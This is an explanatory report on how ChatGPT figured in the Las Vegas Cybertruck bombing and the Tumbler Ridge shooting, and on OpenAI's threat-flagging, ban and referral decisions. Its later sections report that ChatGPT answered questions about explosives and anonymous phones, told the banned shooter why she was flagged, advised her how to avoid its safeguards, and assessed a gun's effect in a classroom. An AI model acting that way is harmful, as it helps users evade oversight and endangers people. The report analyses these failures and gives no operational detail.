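# ChatGPT in the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: how chatbot companies detect and report threats of violence

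## What happened in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge?

Two users of ChatGPT, a chatbot run by the San Francisco company OpenAI, later committed attacks that made news around the world. Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026. Both had written to ChatGPT about weapons or violence beforehand, and after both attacks people asked what OpenAI had seen and whether it should have called the police.

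### The two attacks

Livelsberger was 37, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces who lived in Colorado Springs and had deployed twice to Afghanistan. He parked the truck, full of fireworks and fuel, outside the Trump International Hotel. Shortly before 9 a.m. he shot himself, and the truck blew up. Nobody else died. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to The Associated Press, in *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). In his notes, he called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country. The authorities said he had acted alone.

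Las Vegas police announced on 7 January that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said he knew of no earlier case on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device, CBS News reported. OpenAI said the same day that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts. In the statement, which the Colorado television station KOAA published, the company added that it was working with the police.

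Tumbler Ridge is a mining town of about 2,400 people in northern British Columbia. Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old former student at the town's secondary school, shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then drove to the school and killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, received the first report from the school at about 1:20 p.m., according to the RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026). Another 27 people needed treatment for injuries, two of them for gunshot wounds. Some older articles give different numbers. Global News reported that the RCMP first announced nine dead besides the shooter and corrected the figure to eight the next day. Early stories put the injured at about 25.

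Prosecutors think Van Rootselaar, the only shooter, planned the attack with someone else. In October 2026 they charged a resident of Bellingham, Washington, with conspiring to commit murder. The RCMP (2026) said at the time that it had contacted US authorities within days of the shooting, after receiving information from "one of the online platforms used by the shooter". The RCMP did not name the platform. The accused has not yet stood trial.

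### Flag, human review, ban and referral

OpenAI had dealt with Van Rootselaar eight months before the shooting. The company could take four steps in such cases. An automated system can flag a conversation or account for further examination. In human review, staff read flagged conversations and dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. In a ban, the company closes a user's account for breaking its rules. In a referral, the company chooses to tell the police about a user without a request from them.

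In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned it. OpenAI did not refer it to law enforcement because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. O'Leary also disclosed that, after the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

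No public record shows that Livelsberger's account went through any of these steps while he was alive. The most complete description of OpenAI's side comes from a New York Times article that The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted as *When chatbots are used to plan violence*. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, guns and phones five days before the blast, and an OpenAI investigator looked for his account only after the police had identified him. The Times says they identified him "days later", which is a little loose, because Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues (2025) had published his name by the afternoon of 2 January in *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound*. The date of the investigator's search is not public.

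OpenAI met with British Columbia officials on the day of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and again the next day, partly because it was considering opening an office in the province. Premier David Eby complained that the company's representatives had revealed nothing of concern at either meeting, as CFJC Today reported in *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge*. The first meeting is weak evidence of concealment, since the police did not name the shooter until 11 February. The second is harder to judge without knowing whether it came before or after the police announcement, and whether the representatives knew of the banned account. On 12 February OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the RCMP without telling any member of the government why, according to a provincial statement quoted by Global News.

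### How the cases came to be linked

For more than a year, the Las Vegas bombing was a separate story about ChatGPT. Then on 20 February 2026, ten days after the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, the Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier. The Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) cites an OpenAI spokeswoman, who confirmed on the record that the company had banned the account and considered telling the police. She said OpenAI had decided that the case did not meet its threshold for referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Unnamed sources described the argument inside the company, in which about a dozen employees took part and some urged their leaders to alert Canadian police. The article did not mention Las Vegas.

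The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had contacted its investigators after the attack (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack*, 2026). Federal ministers summoned the company to Ottawa for a meeting on 24 February and came out "disappointed" (Global News, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

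The New York Times connected the two cases in an article on 26 February, the same day as the letter. The article opens with the Cybertruck bombing and asks whether chatbot companies have a duty to warn, meaning a legal obligation to alert a possible victim or the police to a threat made by someone else. Before turning to Van Rootselaar about halfway through, it describes AutoInvestigator, a channel on OpenAI's internal messaging platform where staff see alerts about worrying users. OpenAI created the channel in 2025, after the explosion, and the Times reported that "this monitoring system" flagged Van Rootselaar in June. The bombing may have led OpenAI to build the system, but the Times reported only the order of events, and nobody at OpenAI gives the bombing as the reason in The Star's reprint of the article.

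Local outlets quickly covered the story. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, mentioned both attackers in its first sentence. It guessed that OpenAI had set up its internal flagging "perhaps after this incident", repeated that no employee had checked Livelsberger's logs until after the attack, and noted that police already knew Van Rootselaar from mental-health visits to her home. It also repeated two opinions from the Times. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should judge which threats are credible. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt must warn that person. SFist expected that OpenAI employees would eventually have to testify about a threat they had missed, and the first families sued two months later.

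The SFist piece is a useful summary, but it makes the cases look more alike than the evidence available that week supported. It said Van Rootselaar "also asked the chatbot for help", but the Journal had reported only that she described scenarios of gun violence, and SFist also noted that nobody had published her exact words. It was also imprecise in placing all eight deaths at the school. Another local outlet, Hoodline, covered the Times story the same day in *Vegas Cybertruck Blast Outside Trump Hotel Puts Heat on AI* (2026), an article labeled "AI Assisted", but did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

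### From the first questions to the latest ruling

Pressure on OpenAI continued after February. Solomon asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to have every message flagged in the past year reviewed again, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Solomon later said OpenAI would do so, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit, which covered the talks in *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

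The dispute then moved to a federal court in California. Victims' families filed seven suits there, and survivors and school staff later added 30 more (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia also sued the company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

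OpenAI also wanted the chat records kept sealed, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. In the most recent development, a U.S. judge largely rejected that request on 3 December 2026, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Most of the logs are due to be released on 8 December, but the passages on weapons and explosives will be withheld for now. Much of the public information about the conversations so far comes from the plaintiffs or journalists' unnamed sources, so some details may soon need correcting.

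| Date | Event | Who reported or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 27 December 2024 | Livelsberger asks ChatGPT about explosives, guns and phones. | The Star, from logs OpenAI gave police |
| 1 January 2025 | The Cybertruck explodes in Las Vegas. | The Associated Press |
| 2 January 2025 | Livelsberger's name is public by the afternoon. | Copp and colleagues |
| After police identify him; day not public | An OpenAI investigator searches for his account and finds it. OpenAI later gives police the logs. | The Star |
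| 7 January 2025 | Police announce his use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says it is helping them. | KOAA |
| 2025, after the explosion | OpenAI creates AutoInvestigator. | The Star |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's system flags Van Rootselaar's account. Staff review it, and the company bans it without a referral. | O'Leary, for OpenAI |
| After the ban; dates not public | Van Rootselaar uses a second account, which OpenAI does not detect. | O'Leary; The Canadian Press |
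| "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | OpenAI makes its referral criteria more flexible. It does not answer questions about the date. | O'Leary; Global News |
| 10 February 2026 | Van Rootselaar kills eight people. OpenAI meets a provincial minister the same day. | RCMP; CFJC Today |
| 11 February 2026 | The RCMP names the shooter. OpenAI, at some point afterwards, finds the second account and tells police. | Global News; O'Leary |
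| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI asks British Columbia for an RCMP contact. | Global News, from the province |
| 20 February 2026 | The Journal reveals the June 2025 ban, and OpenAI confirms it. | The Wall Street Journal |
| 24 February 2026 | OpenAI meets federal ministers in Ottawa. | Global News |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI discloses the second account and says it would now refer the first. The Times article appears. | O'Leary; Hoodline |
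| By 5 March 2026 | Solomon asks for a new look at a year of flagged messages. | Osman |
| Spring 2026 | Altman writes to the town that he is "deeply sorry" OpenAI did not alert police. | The Canadian Press |
| 2 September 2026 | Lawyers announce 30 new suits, which bring the total to 37. | Chiang |
| By 18 September 2026 | OpenAI files dozens of motions to dismiss. | Weichel |
| By 22 September 2026 | British Columbia sues OpenAI. | Moon |
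| 6 October 2026 | US authorities announce the arrest of the alleged co-conspirator. | RCMP |
| By 19 November 2026 | OpenAI asks the judge to throw out the suits and keep the chats sealed. | McIntyre |
| 3 December 2026 | The judge orders most of the chat logs released on 8 December. | The Canadian Press |

In the Las Vegas rows, OpenAI first appears after Livelsberger's death. ChatGPT had answered his questions five days before the truck exploded. As far as anyone has disclosed, there was no warning before the explosion, and no OpenAI employee had read the exchange. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's system raised a flag and its staff read the conversations, but the company did not tell the police in the eight months before the shooting.

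OpenAI's statement of 7 January 2025 did not address whether any automated system had flagged Livelsberger's questions. Reporters asked Sheriff McMahill whether an agency could have flagged them, and he did not believe that the capability existed, KOAA reported. Five months later, OpenAI's system flagged Van Rootselaar.

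## What did the Las Vegas bomber ask ChatGPT, and when did OpenAI find out?

Livelsberger typed his questions into ChatGPT on 27 December 2024, five days before he died. Las Vegas police showed some of them on slides at a briefing on 7 January 2025. Most of what the public knows about the exchange comes from those slides, officials' remarks that day and chat logs that The New York Times quoted a year later. Reporters have quoted several of his questions but hardly any of ChatGPT's replies, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot helped him.

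### When he asked, and for how long

The date of the questions is fairly certain. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025), published on the day of the briefing, reports that he asked them on 27 December, the day before he rented the truck in Denver. The Times article, as reprinted by The Star, puts them five days before the explosion, which is the same day. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025) says only "several days before", which is consistent. One later newspaper article mistakenly dates the briefing to 6 January, but reports from the day agree that it took place on Tuesday the 7th.

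The length of the exchange is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* counted at least 17 prompts within one hour. TechSpot also reported an hour, but it may have taken the figure from Tom's Hardware, since both describe ChatGPT as "instrumental". The fullest account of the briefing, KTNV's *Investigators* (2025), says the bomber asked questions "through the course of his planning", which could mean several sittings. The dated evidence best fits a single session on 27 December, but nobody has published his full ChatGPT history, so he may have returned to the subject.

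Livelsberger also kept a journal on his phone, which he called a surveillance log. According to KTNV's summary, he bought guns on 27 December, the same day as the ChatGPT session. It isn't clear whether he bought them before or after he asked ChatGPT where to find them. The next day he collected the truck and bought exploding targets, which shooters use for practice. He bought camping gear and fuel on 29 December.

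On 31 December he was still writing about attacking the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon in Arizona, and police do not know why he drove to Las Vegas instead. The Times describes his questions as covering a route "from Colorado to Nevada", but that description may be based on knowing where he ended up. Even a complete record of his ChatGPT session might not mention the Trump hotel.

### The questions

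Many of the bomber's questions were about explosive material: how much he would need, how fireworks compared with stronger explosives, and how to set the material off. He also asked about the legal limit on buying exploding targets in Colorado, and where he could buy guns, fireworks and explosive material along his route. *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (Catalini, 2025) reported that he asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

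Livelsberger also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information, though reports disagree about this question. KTNV reported Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren as saying that he had asked how to buy a firearm without identifying himself. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* refers to a phone, as does the line the Times quoted from the logs. The phone seems more likely, though he could have asked about both.

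Several of these questions are ordinary on their own. Target shooters want to know what they can legally buy, and many people look for fireworks in the last week of December. The questions look much more suspicious when asked within an hour, alongside others about an anonymous phone and setting off explosives. None of the questions that reporters quoted mentions a target or a wish to hurt anyone, but he didn't disguise what he was asking about. Tom's Hardware noted that the prompts on the slides were in simple English, without the tricks people use to get around a chatbot's restrictions.

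### How ChatGPT answered

In a short statement, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Verge that the company's models "are designed to refuse harmful instructions" and that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger public information along with warnings. Other news organizations received the same statement.

The first part of that statement is about design, and the second is about what happened. OpenAI in effect conceded that ChatGPT had answered him. It did not claim that ChatGPT had refused any of his questions, or say how many answers carried a warning or how strong the warnings were. The statement would fit anything from a closing reminder to follow local law to a blunt objection to the whole line of questioning.

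Reporters sought the missing information by asking ChatGPT the questions themselves. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a journalist put 22 of Livelsberger's questions to ChatGPT and got in-depth answers to 21. ChatGPT declined to answer the other, about setting off the explosives, citing OpenAI's usage policies. The Verge also found that the queries still worked.

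These tests are useful but limited, because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on different days and OpenAI changes the underlying models. The answers the journalists got in January may differ from those Livelsberger got in December. For example, ChatGPT refused the journalists only once, but Tom's Hardware reported that it had given Livelsberger an answer on a closely related point.

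### Did the answers help him?

Sheriff Kevin McMahill said there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to "help plan his attack", according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). Koren described what Livelsberger had been "trying to figure out" with it.

Some coverage turned those claims about planning into a claim about the result. Tom's Hardware wrote that Koren had confirmed ChatGPT was "instrumental in making the blast plan work", and suggested that the explosion might have been smaller without it. In the remarks that ABC News and KTNV attribute to him, Koren describes what Livelsberger wanted to learn but doesn't say that ChatGPT's answers made the device work.

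The physical evidence also casts doubt on the stronger claim. Kenny Cooper of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which examined the truck, said investigators had not established what set off the explosion. Officials described it as a fuel explosion, weaker than the other material in the truck could have caused. Cooper did not know whether the more powerful explosives had failed or Livelsberger had decided against using them, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. If the more powerful explosives never went off, ChatGPT's answers about them contributed little to the blast that injured seven people.

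ChatGPT's answers may have made it easier for Livelsberger to buy exploding targets. Koren said financial records and the journal confirmed that Livelsberger had bought them, and the journal dates the purchase to the day after the session. Livelsberger believed they were the brand he had asked about, but they were a different product. He seems to have acted on what he had just read, but he named the brand in his question, so he probably already knew of it, unless ChatGPT had mentioned it in an earlier reply.

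Livelsberger's training also suggests that he probably did not need a chatbot to teach him the basics of explosives. He had been in the army for nearly two decades. He never held a formal explosives post, but members of Special Forces teams learn to use and build explosives, and his uncle described him as skilled with them. Other Special Forces soldiers thought that someone with his background could have built something far deadlier if he had wanted to.

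The bomber may have asked ChatGPT because he was using shop-bought products, which are not what soldiers train with. Special Forces training does not cover Colorado's purchase limits or the opening hours of a fireworks store. If so, ChatGPT supplied civilian details he lacked, and he asked the more technical questions to check his assumptions about unfamiliar materials. This would explain why an expert asked beginner's questions, but nothing in the published record confirms it.

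A search engine would have given Livelsberger most of the information he got from ChatGPT. Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor who studies how societies adopt new technologies, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that he saw nothing Livelsberger "couldn't have found elsewhere". He said he would worry if a chatbot had produced hard-to-get information about a biological weapon. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, said people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago.

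Gunkel did see a difference in speed, because with a search engine Livelsberger would have had to sort through results and read the documents to find what he needed. The newspaper got direct responses to all 22 questions in less than eight minutes. Livelsberger had five days and a car, so the time saved probably made no difference to him. It could matter more to someone who would have lost interest or patience halfway through the reading.

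Other experts in the same article were more worried. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the answers were clearly the kind that a developer would "want the model to just shut down". Pierson argued that it is bad in itself when a company's models give out dangerous information against its wishes, because this suggests that the company's controls are insufficient. OpenAI's rules at the time barred people from using its services to develop weapons or harm others.

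Maynard argues that this bombing would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Pierson argues that ChatGPT's controls let through questions they should have stopped, whoever was asking. Both claims can be true, but the two disagree about whether the episode exposed a fault in ChatGPT. Maynard saw no evidence of anything "fundamentally wrong" with it.

Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist, said that an accomplice who answered such questions in person might face charges, but that the accomplices here are either not human or are people "sheltered from liability" by the software between them and the crime. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, considered the alarm overblown. McSherry called ChatGPT a tool and thought the attention to it was distracting people from the harder question of why Livelsberger did what he did.

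On the evidence so far, ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time but did not enable him to do anything he couldn't have done without it. The full log could change that judgment, especially if it contains detailed technical help that the police chose not to show.

### Was it the first such case?

At the briefing, McMahill called the bombing "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. The Times article in February 2026 dropped the caveat "that I'm aware of", reporting that Las Vegas officials said it was the first time anyone had used ChatGPT to build a bomb on US soil.

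The original version is plausible but does not establish much. A county sheriff does not hear about every case elsewhere, and McMahill did not cite a search of national records. Police also find out about a suspect's chatbot use only if they look for it, so an earlier bomb-maker's questions could easily have gone unread on a seized phone. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a little over two years earlier, and Maynard warned in the same month that police forces that ignored how people were using such tools would be "blindsided".

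The word "help" in the remark is also open to question. There is good evidence that the man consulted ChatGPT while preparing the bomb, but whether ChatGPT helped him make it depends on the dispute about its answers, which the police did not settle.

### How the exchange came to light

The police identified Livelsberger first. The public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that when his name came out on 2 January, they were still waiting for DNA tests to confirm his identity. That delay may be why the Times wrote that they identified him "days later".

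An investigator at OpenAI then searched for the named man and found that he had used ChatGPT. The Times does not give the date of the search, but it most likely took place between that day and 7 January, when police presented his questions to ChatGPT and OpenAI said it was working with them. OpenAI gave the chat logs to the Las Vegas police at some point after the attack.

The police may have had a source for Livelsberger's questions besides OpenAI. They published a 78-page review of their response in November 2025, and according to The Black Vault, a website that archives government documents, their forensic laboratory recovered his "chat history" and internet searches from one of his two iPhones. The chat history could include his ChatGPT conversations or only his text messages. Detectives may therefore have found the questions on the phone before OpenAI sent anything, in which case the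 company's logs confirmed what they already had.

It is also unclear whether the police or OpenAI made contact first. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025) mentions 62 search warrants, which produced material including phone data, bank records and video, but it does not connect any of the warrants to OpenAI. The company may have handed over the logs in response to a warrant, or it may have contacted the police unasked, which would count as a referral, though one made after the user's death.

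More details may take a while to come out. On 9 January, two days after the briefing, the Defense Department classified Livelsberger's manifesto, and federal authorities took over the whole investigation. In their November review, the Las Vegas police repeated that he had used generative AI to help plan the attack.

### Did anything raise a flag beforehand?

Public sources do not show whether an OpenAI system flagged Livelsberger's account before the explosion. Tom's Hardware wrote at the time that it was unclear whether his questions had triggered any safeguard, and OpenAI has published nothing since that resolves the question.

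The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Sheriff McMahill did not think the searches could have raised any flags. In longer accounts, he was answering a question about whether a government agency could have spotted the prompts, not whether OpenAI could have. He had no obvious way of knowing what OpenAI's own software was doing on 27 December.

The warnings that OpenAI mentioned do not settle the question either, because ChatGPT could have warned the user in its answer without any system flagging the conversation to the company.

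OpenAI had some form of monitoring at the time. The Las Vegas Review-Journal found that in usage policies dated January 2024, the company told users that "we proactively monitor for new abuse trends". Monitoring for trends is not the same as checking each conversation for a possible bomber, and OpenAI did not create the internal alert channel described by the Times until after the attack.

The best clue is that the investigator had to check whether the bomber had used ChatGPT, and so presumably did not already have his account on a list of dangerous users. The investigator therefore probably did not know of any earlier human review of the account. The account could still have been flagged without anyone reading the flag, or before staff had matched the account to his name. OpenAI could determine from its own records whether the account had been flagged earlier, but it has not publicly answered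 the question.

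## What did OpenAI know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter before the attack?

OpenAI employees read some of Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT in June 2025, and the company closed her account. OpenAI says it learned only after the shooting that she had returned using a second account. Journalists have since described the contents of both accounts, and most of the worst material appears to come from the second. By the day of the attack, she had sent ChatGPT far more than OpenAI has acknowledged anyone read.

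### June 2025, step by step

The evidence about June varies a lot in quality. OpenAI's formal account, O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, is short. The Wall Street Journal based its description of the argument inside the company on unnamed sources. The victims' families and the survivors allege more in their lawsuits, but no court has yet decided whether their claims are true.

| Step | Confirmed by OpenAI | Reported from unnamed sources | Alleged in the lawsuits |
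|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | They broke its usage policy. | She described scenarios of gun violence. | They posed a credible threat to real people. |
| Flag | An automated system detected the account. | The gun-violence scenarios set off the flag. | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". |
| Human review | Staff checked whether she had broken the rules and whether to make a referral. | Some staff saw an intent to commit real violence. | Investigators recommended telling the RCMP. |
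| Debate | The company considered telling the police. | About a dozen employees took part, and some urged leaders to call the police. | The global affairs team overruled the investigators. |
| Decision | OpenAI saw no "credible and imminent planning" and made no referral. | Company leaders decided. | Sam Altman ratified the decision. |
| Ban | OpenAI closed the account in June. | The same. | Leaders chose a ban instead of a call to the police. |

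The conversations ran over several days in June, according to Briefly's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*, an aggregator's copy of a news story. In September 2026 the US magazine Mother Jones gave a more specific reason for the ban than OpenAI had, reporting that Van Rootselaar had asked ChatGPT for help with scenarios of mass murder at a "famous real-world mall", as quoted in The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). If so, the reviewers read chats about attacking a real place, but she attacked a different one eight months later.

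According to a lawsuit on behalf of a 12-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar gravely wounded, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). "Planning" may just be part of the category's name, so the flag doesn't necessarily mean that the software found a plan.

O'Leary wrote that the case went to human review partly to determine whether the account warranted a referral to the police. That question was therefore part of the review from the start, so worried employees did not have to raise it on their own.

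Some staff who read the conversations believed that she intended to commit real violence, according to a summary of the Journal's report in The Peak, a Canadian newsletter. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police, as The Associated Press (2026) reported, but O'Leary's letter does not mention any disagreement among staff. Mother Jones therefore went slightly too far when it wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI had later confirmed the Journal's sequence of events.

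After the attack, OpenAI also gave general reasons for caution. A spokesperson said the company had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy. The Journal reported that another consideration was the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family.

By June 2025, when its system flagged Van Rootselaar, OpenAI had good reason to take such conversations seriously. It knew about Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber. In late April it learned of a mass shooting at Florida State University and identified a ChatGPT account that it believed belonged to the suspect, according to a company statement quoted by Mother Jones.

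O'Leary's admission that OpenAI would now refer the account under its revised criteria is the best official evidence of how serious the June conversations were. The company said this after the attack, and hindsight may have made the answer easier, but the material in the account had not changed.

### Who decided not to call the police?

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended alerting the police and that the leadership overruled it. This goes further than the Journal's account, in which only a few people on the team wanted to call the police. Nobody has published an internal message or document that would show which account is right.

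The plaintiffs in the 30 suits filed in September 2026 blame OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and public policy under Chris Lehane (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint, from a seventh-grade teacher at the school, alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman, the chief executive, ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it at first hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

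Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the referral decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and denied that public relations or politics played any part.

Kwon firmly denied the allegations about Lehane and about motive. But in the remarks Bond quoted, Kwon did not say who had made the decision, whether Altman had approved it, or whether the investigators had recommended a referral. Even if the plaintiffs are wrong about Lehane, somebody senior could still have overruled the people who had read the conversations, as they allege.

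British Columbia, which is suing both OpenAI and Altman, also blames the company's leaders. According to Lee, a lawyer who wrote a blog post about the case, the province claims that the safety team found a credible and specific threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but the leaders overruled it. The B.C. government (2026) made a milder claim in a news release about its legal plans, saying that safety teams had flagged the prompts and leaders had not told the police. It attributed this to "internal reports from OpenAI". No such reports are public, and the province may have meant the Journal's article.

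The same release accused OpenAI of failing to report "explicit, flagged threats". In a September statement from the B.C. government (2026), Attorney General Niki Sharma repeated the phrase and called the failure "documented". OpenAI has admitted that it did not tell the police, so the failure to report is well documented. The claim that the threats were explicit is harder to support, because the Journal and Mother Jones both wrote of scenarios, which a person can describe in detail without saying that they mean to carry them out.

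The two sides may also disagree less about the facts than it seems. The plaintiffs say the investigators saw a credible threat, while OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. Both could be true if reviewers believed that Van Rootselaar was dangerous but found no sign that she would act soon. In that case, the argument was about how much it should matter whether an attack was imminent.

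### The second account

OpenAI has not explained how Van Rootselaar got past its system for catching banned users who return. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports only that she had "somehow evaded" it.

Nobody has published the date she opened her second account. She seems to have been using it by September 2025, because OpenAI had closed her first account by then and Mother Jones reported that she uploaded a photograph to ChatGPT that month. The magazine also reported exchanges with ChatGPT on the day of the shooting, which would mean she was back on it for more than four months.

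OpenAI found the second account after the RCMP had named her, and O'Leary wrote that the company immediately shared it with the police. The order of events suggests that someone searched for her name, as an investigator had searched for Livelsberger's a year earlier. If her name was enough to find the account in February, OpenAI may have had the information to connect the two accounts months before. But the company has not described how it made the match. Checking names automatically is also harder than searching for one name from the news, because the check must avoid locking out everyone who shares a name with a banned user.

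The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI failed to act when she created the account. OpenAI says it was not aware of the account. It is still unclear whether the automated system flagged any of the new conversations, which it could have done without anyone realizing that the company had banned the user. Mark Follman, who wrote the Mother Jones reports, told CTV News that he had asked OpenAI about this and received no answer. He also asked why the system had flagged nothing, if that was the case (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

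According to Follman's reporting, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account. If she did, OpenAI could have learned from the chat itself that a banned user had returned, without matching names or anything else. It would have needed a system that could recognize such a statement and pass it to a person.

Harrison Dupré (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that the ban "did next to nothing". That looks about right in this case, because Van Rootselaar started another set of conversations with the same chatbot after the ban.

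It is harder to judge how well bans work in general, because some banned users presumably give up and don't make the news. A threat-assessment specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones in April that people planning violence often get around bans and carry on. The specialist described a recent case in which someone evaded a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

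A ban also tells the user that the company has noticed them, without alerting parents, doctors or police who could help or stop them. A source in Canadian law enforcement told the magazine that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." As far as anyone has reported, Van Rootselaar did not switch to a competitor. She came back to ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI another chance to notice her.

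The case is a good argument for following up after a ban when reviewers have seriously considered calling the police. It is a weaker argument against banning accounts, because leaving the first account open would have let OpenAI keep monitoring it, but ChatGPT would also have kept answering the shooter there.

### What the conversations reportedly contained

For seven months after the shooting, the public knew almost nothing about what Van Rootselaar had written to ChatGPT. Mother Jones published the first detailed account on 24 September 2026. Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of her ChatGPT history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. The article did not disclose its sources.

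According to Follman, the accounts contained long fantasies about mass killings, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious. She also uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. ChatGPT reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged her first account and advised her how to avoid its safeguards. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got answers anyway, including a description of how effective a gun would be in a crowded classroom. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past shootings.

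Readers have some reason for caution because Follman chose the excerpts, and an article about a massacre will naturally quote the worst parts of the conversation. Without the full history, readers can't tell how often ChatGPT refused or how much of the conversation was about something else. The magazine's parent organization, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as Mother Jones disclosed in April. OpenAI denies those allegations.

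The reporting has held up so far, though, and OpenAI has not publicly disputed the quotations. In her ruling of 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley wrote that media coverage had already made many of the communications public, according to The Canadian Press. She also allowed redactions for conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The ruling is consistent with Follman's general account, but it doesn't verify any particular quotation.

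In the ruling, Corley described the user as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 in June 2025. Public accounts do not yet establish whether she told ChatGPT about her age and mental health before the ban, in which case OpenAI's reviewers may have seen it, or afterwards, in which case they did not.

The same uncertainty applies to most of the Mother Jones material. The advice on avoiding safeguards must have come after the ban, since she was asking about the ban, and the conversations on the day of the shooting must have come after it too. Neither could have influenced the June decision, but they raise doubts about how ChatGPT behaved and about why OpenAI's systems did not flag a dangerous user to staff a second time.

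OpenAI did not respond to several requests for comment from The Canadian Press, and Follman said the company had declined to answer any of his questions about his reporting over several months.

B.C. Attorney General Sharma said she was shocked by the report, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). She wrote to the federal government asking for Criminal Code changes that would make AI companies more accountable. Premier David Eby, then campaigning in a provincial election, said criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate. Sharma said it was up to the RCMP whether to pursue charges.

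Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, called the account "horrifying" but would not discuss the details while police were investigating. His office said he had not previously known about the specific conversations. O'Leary had told him in the February letter that a second account existed, but not what was in it.

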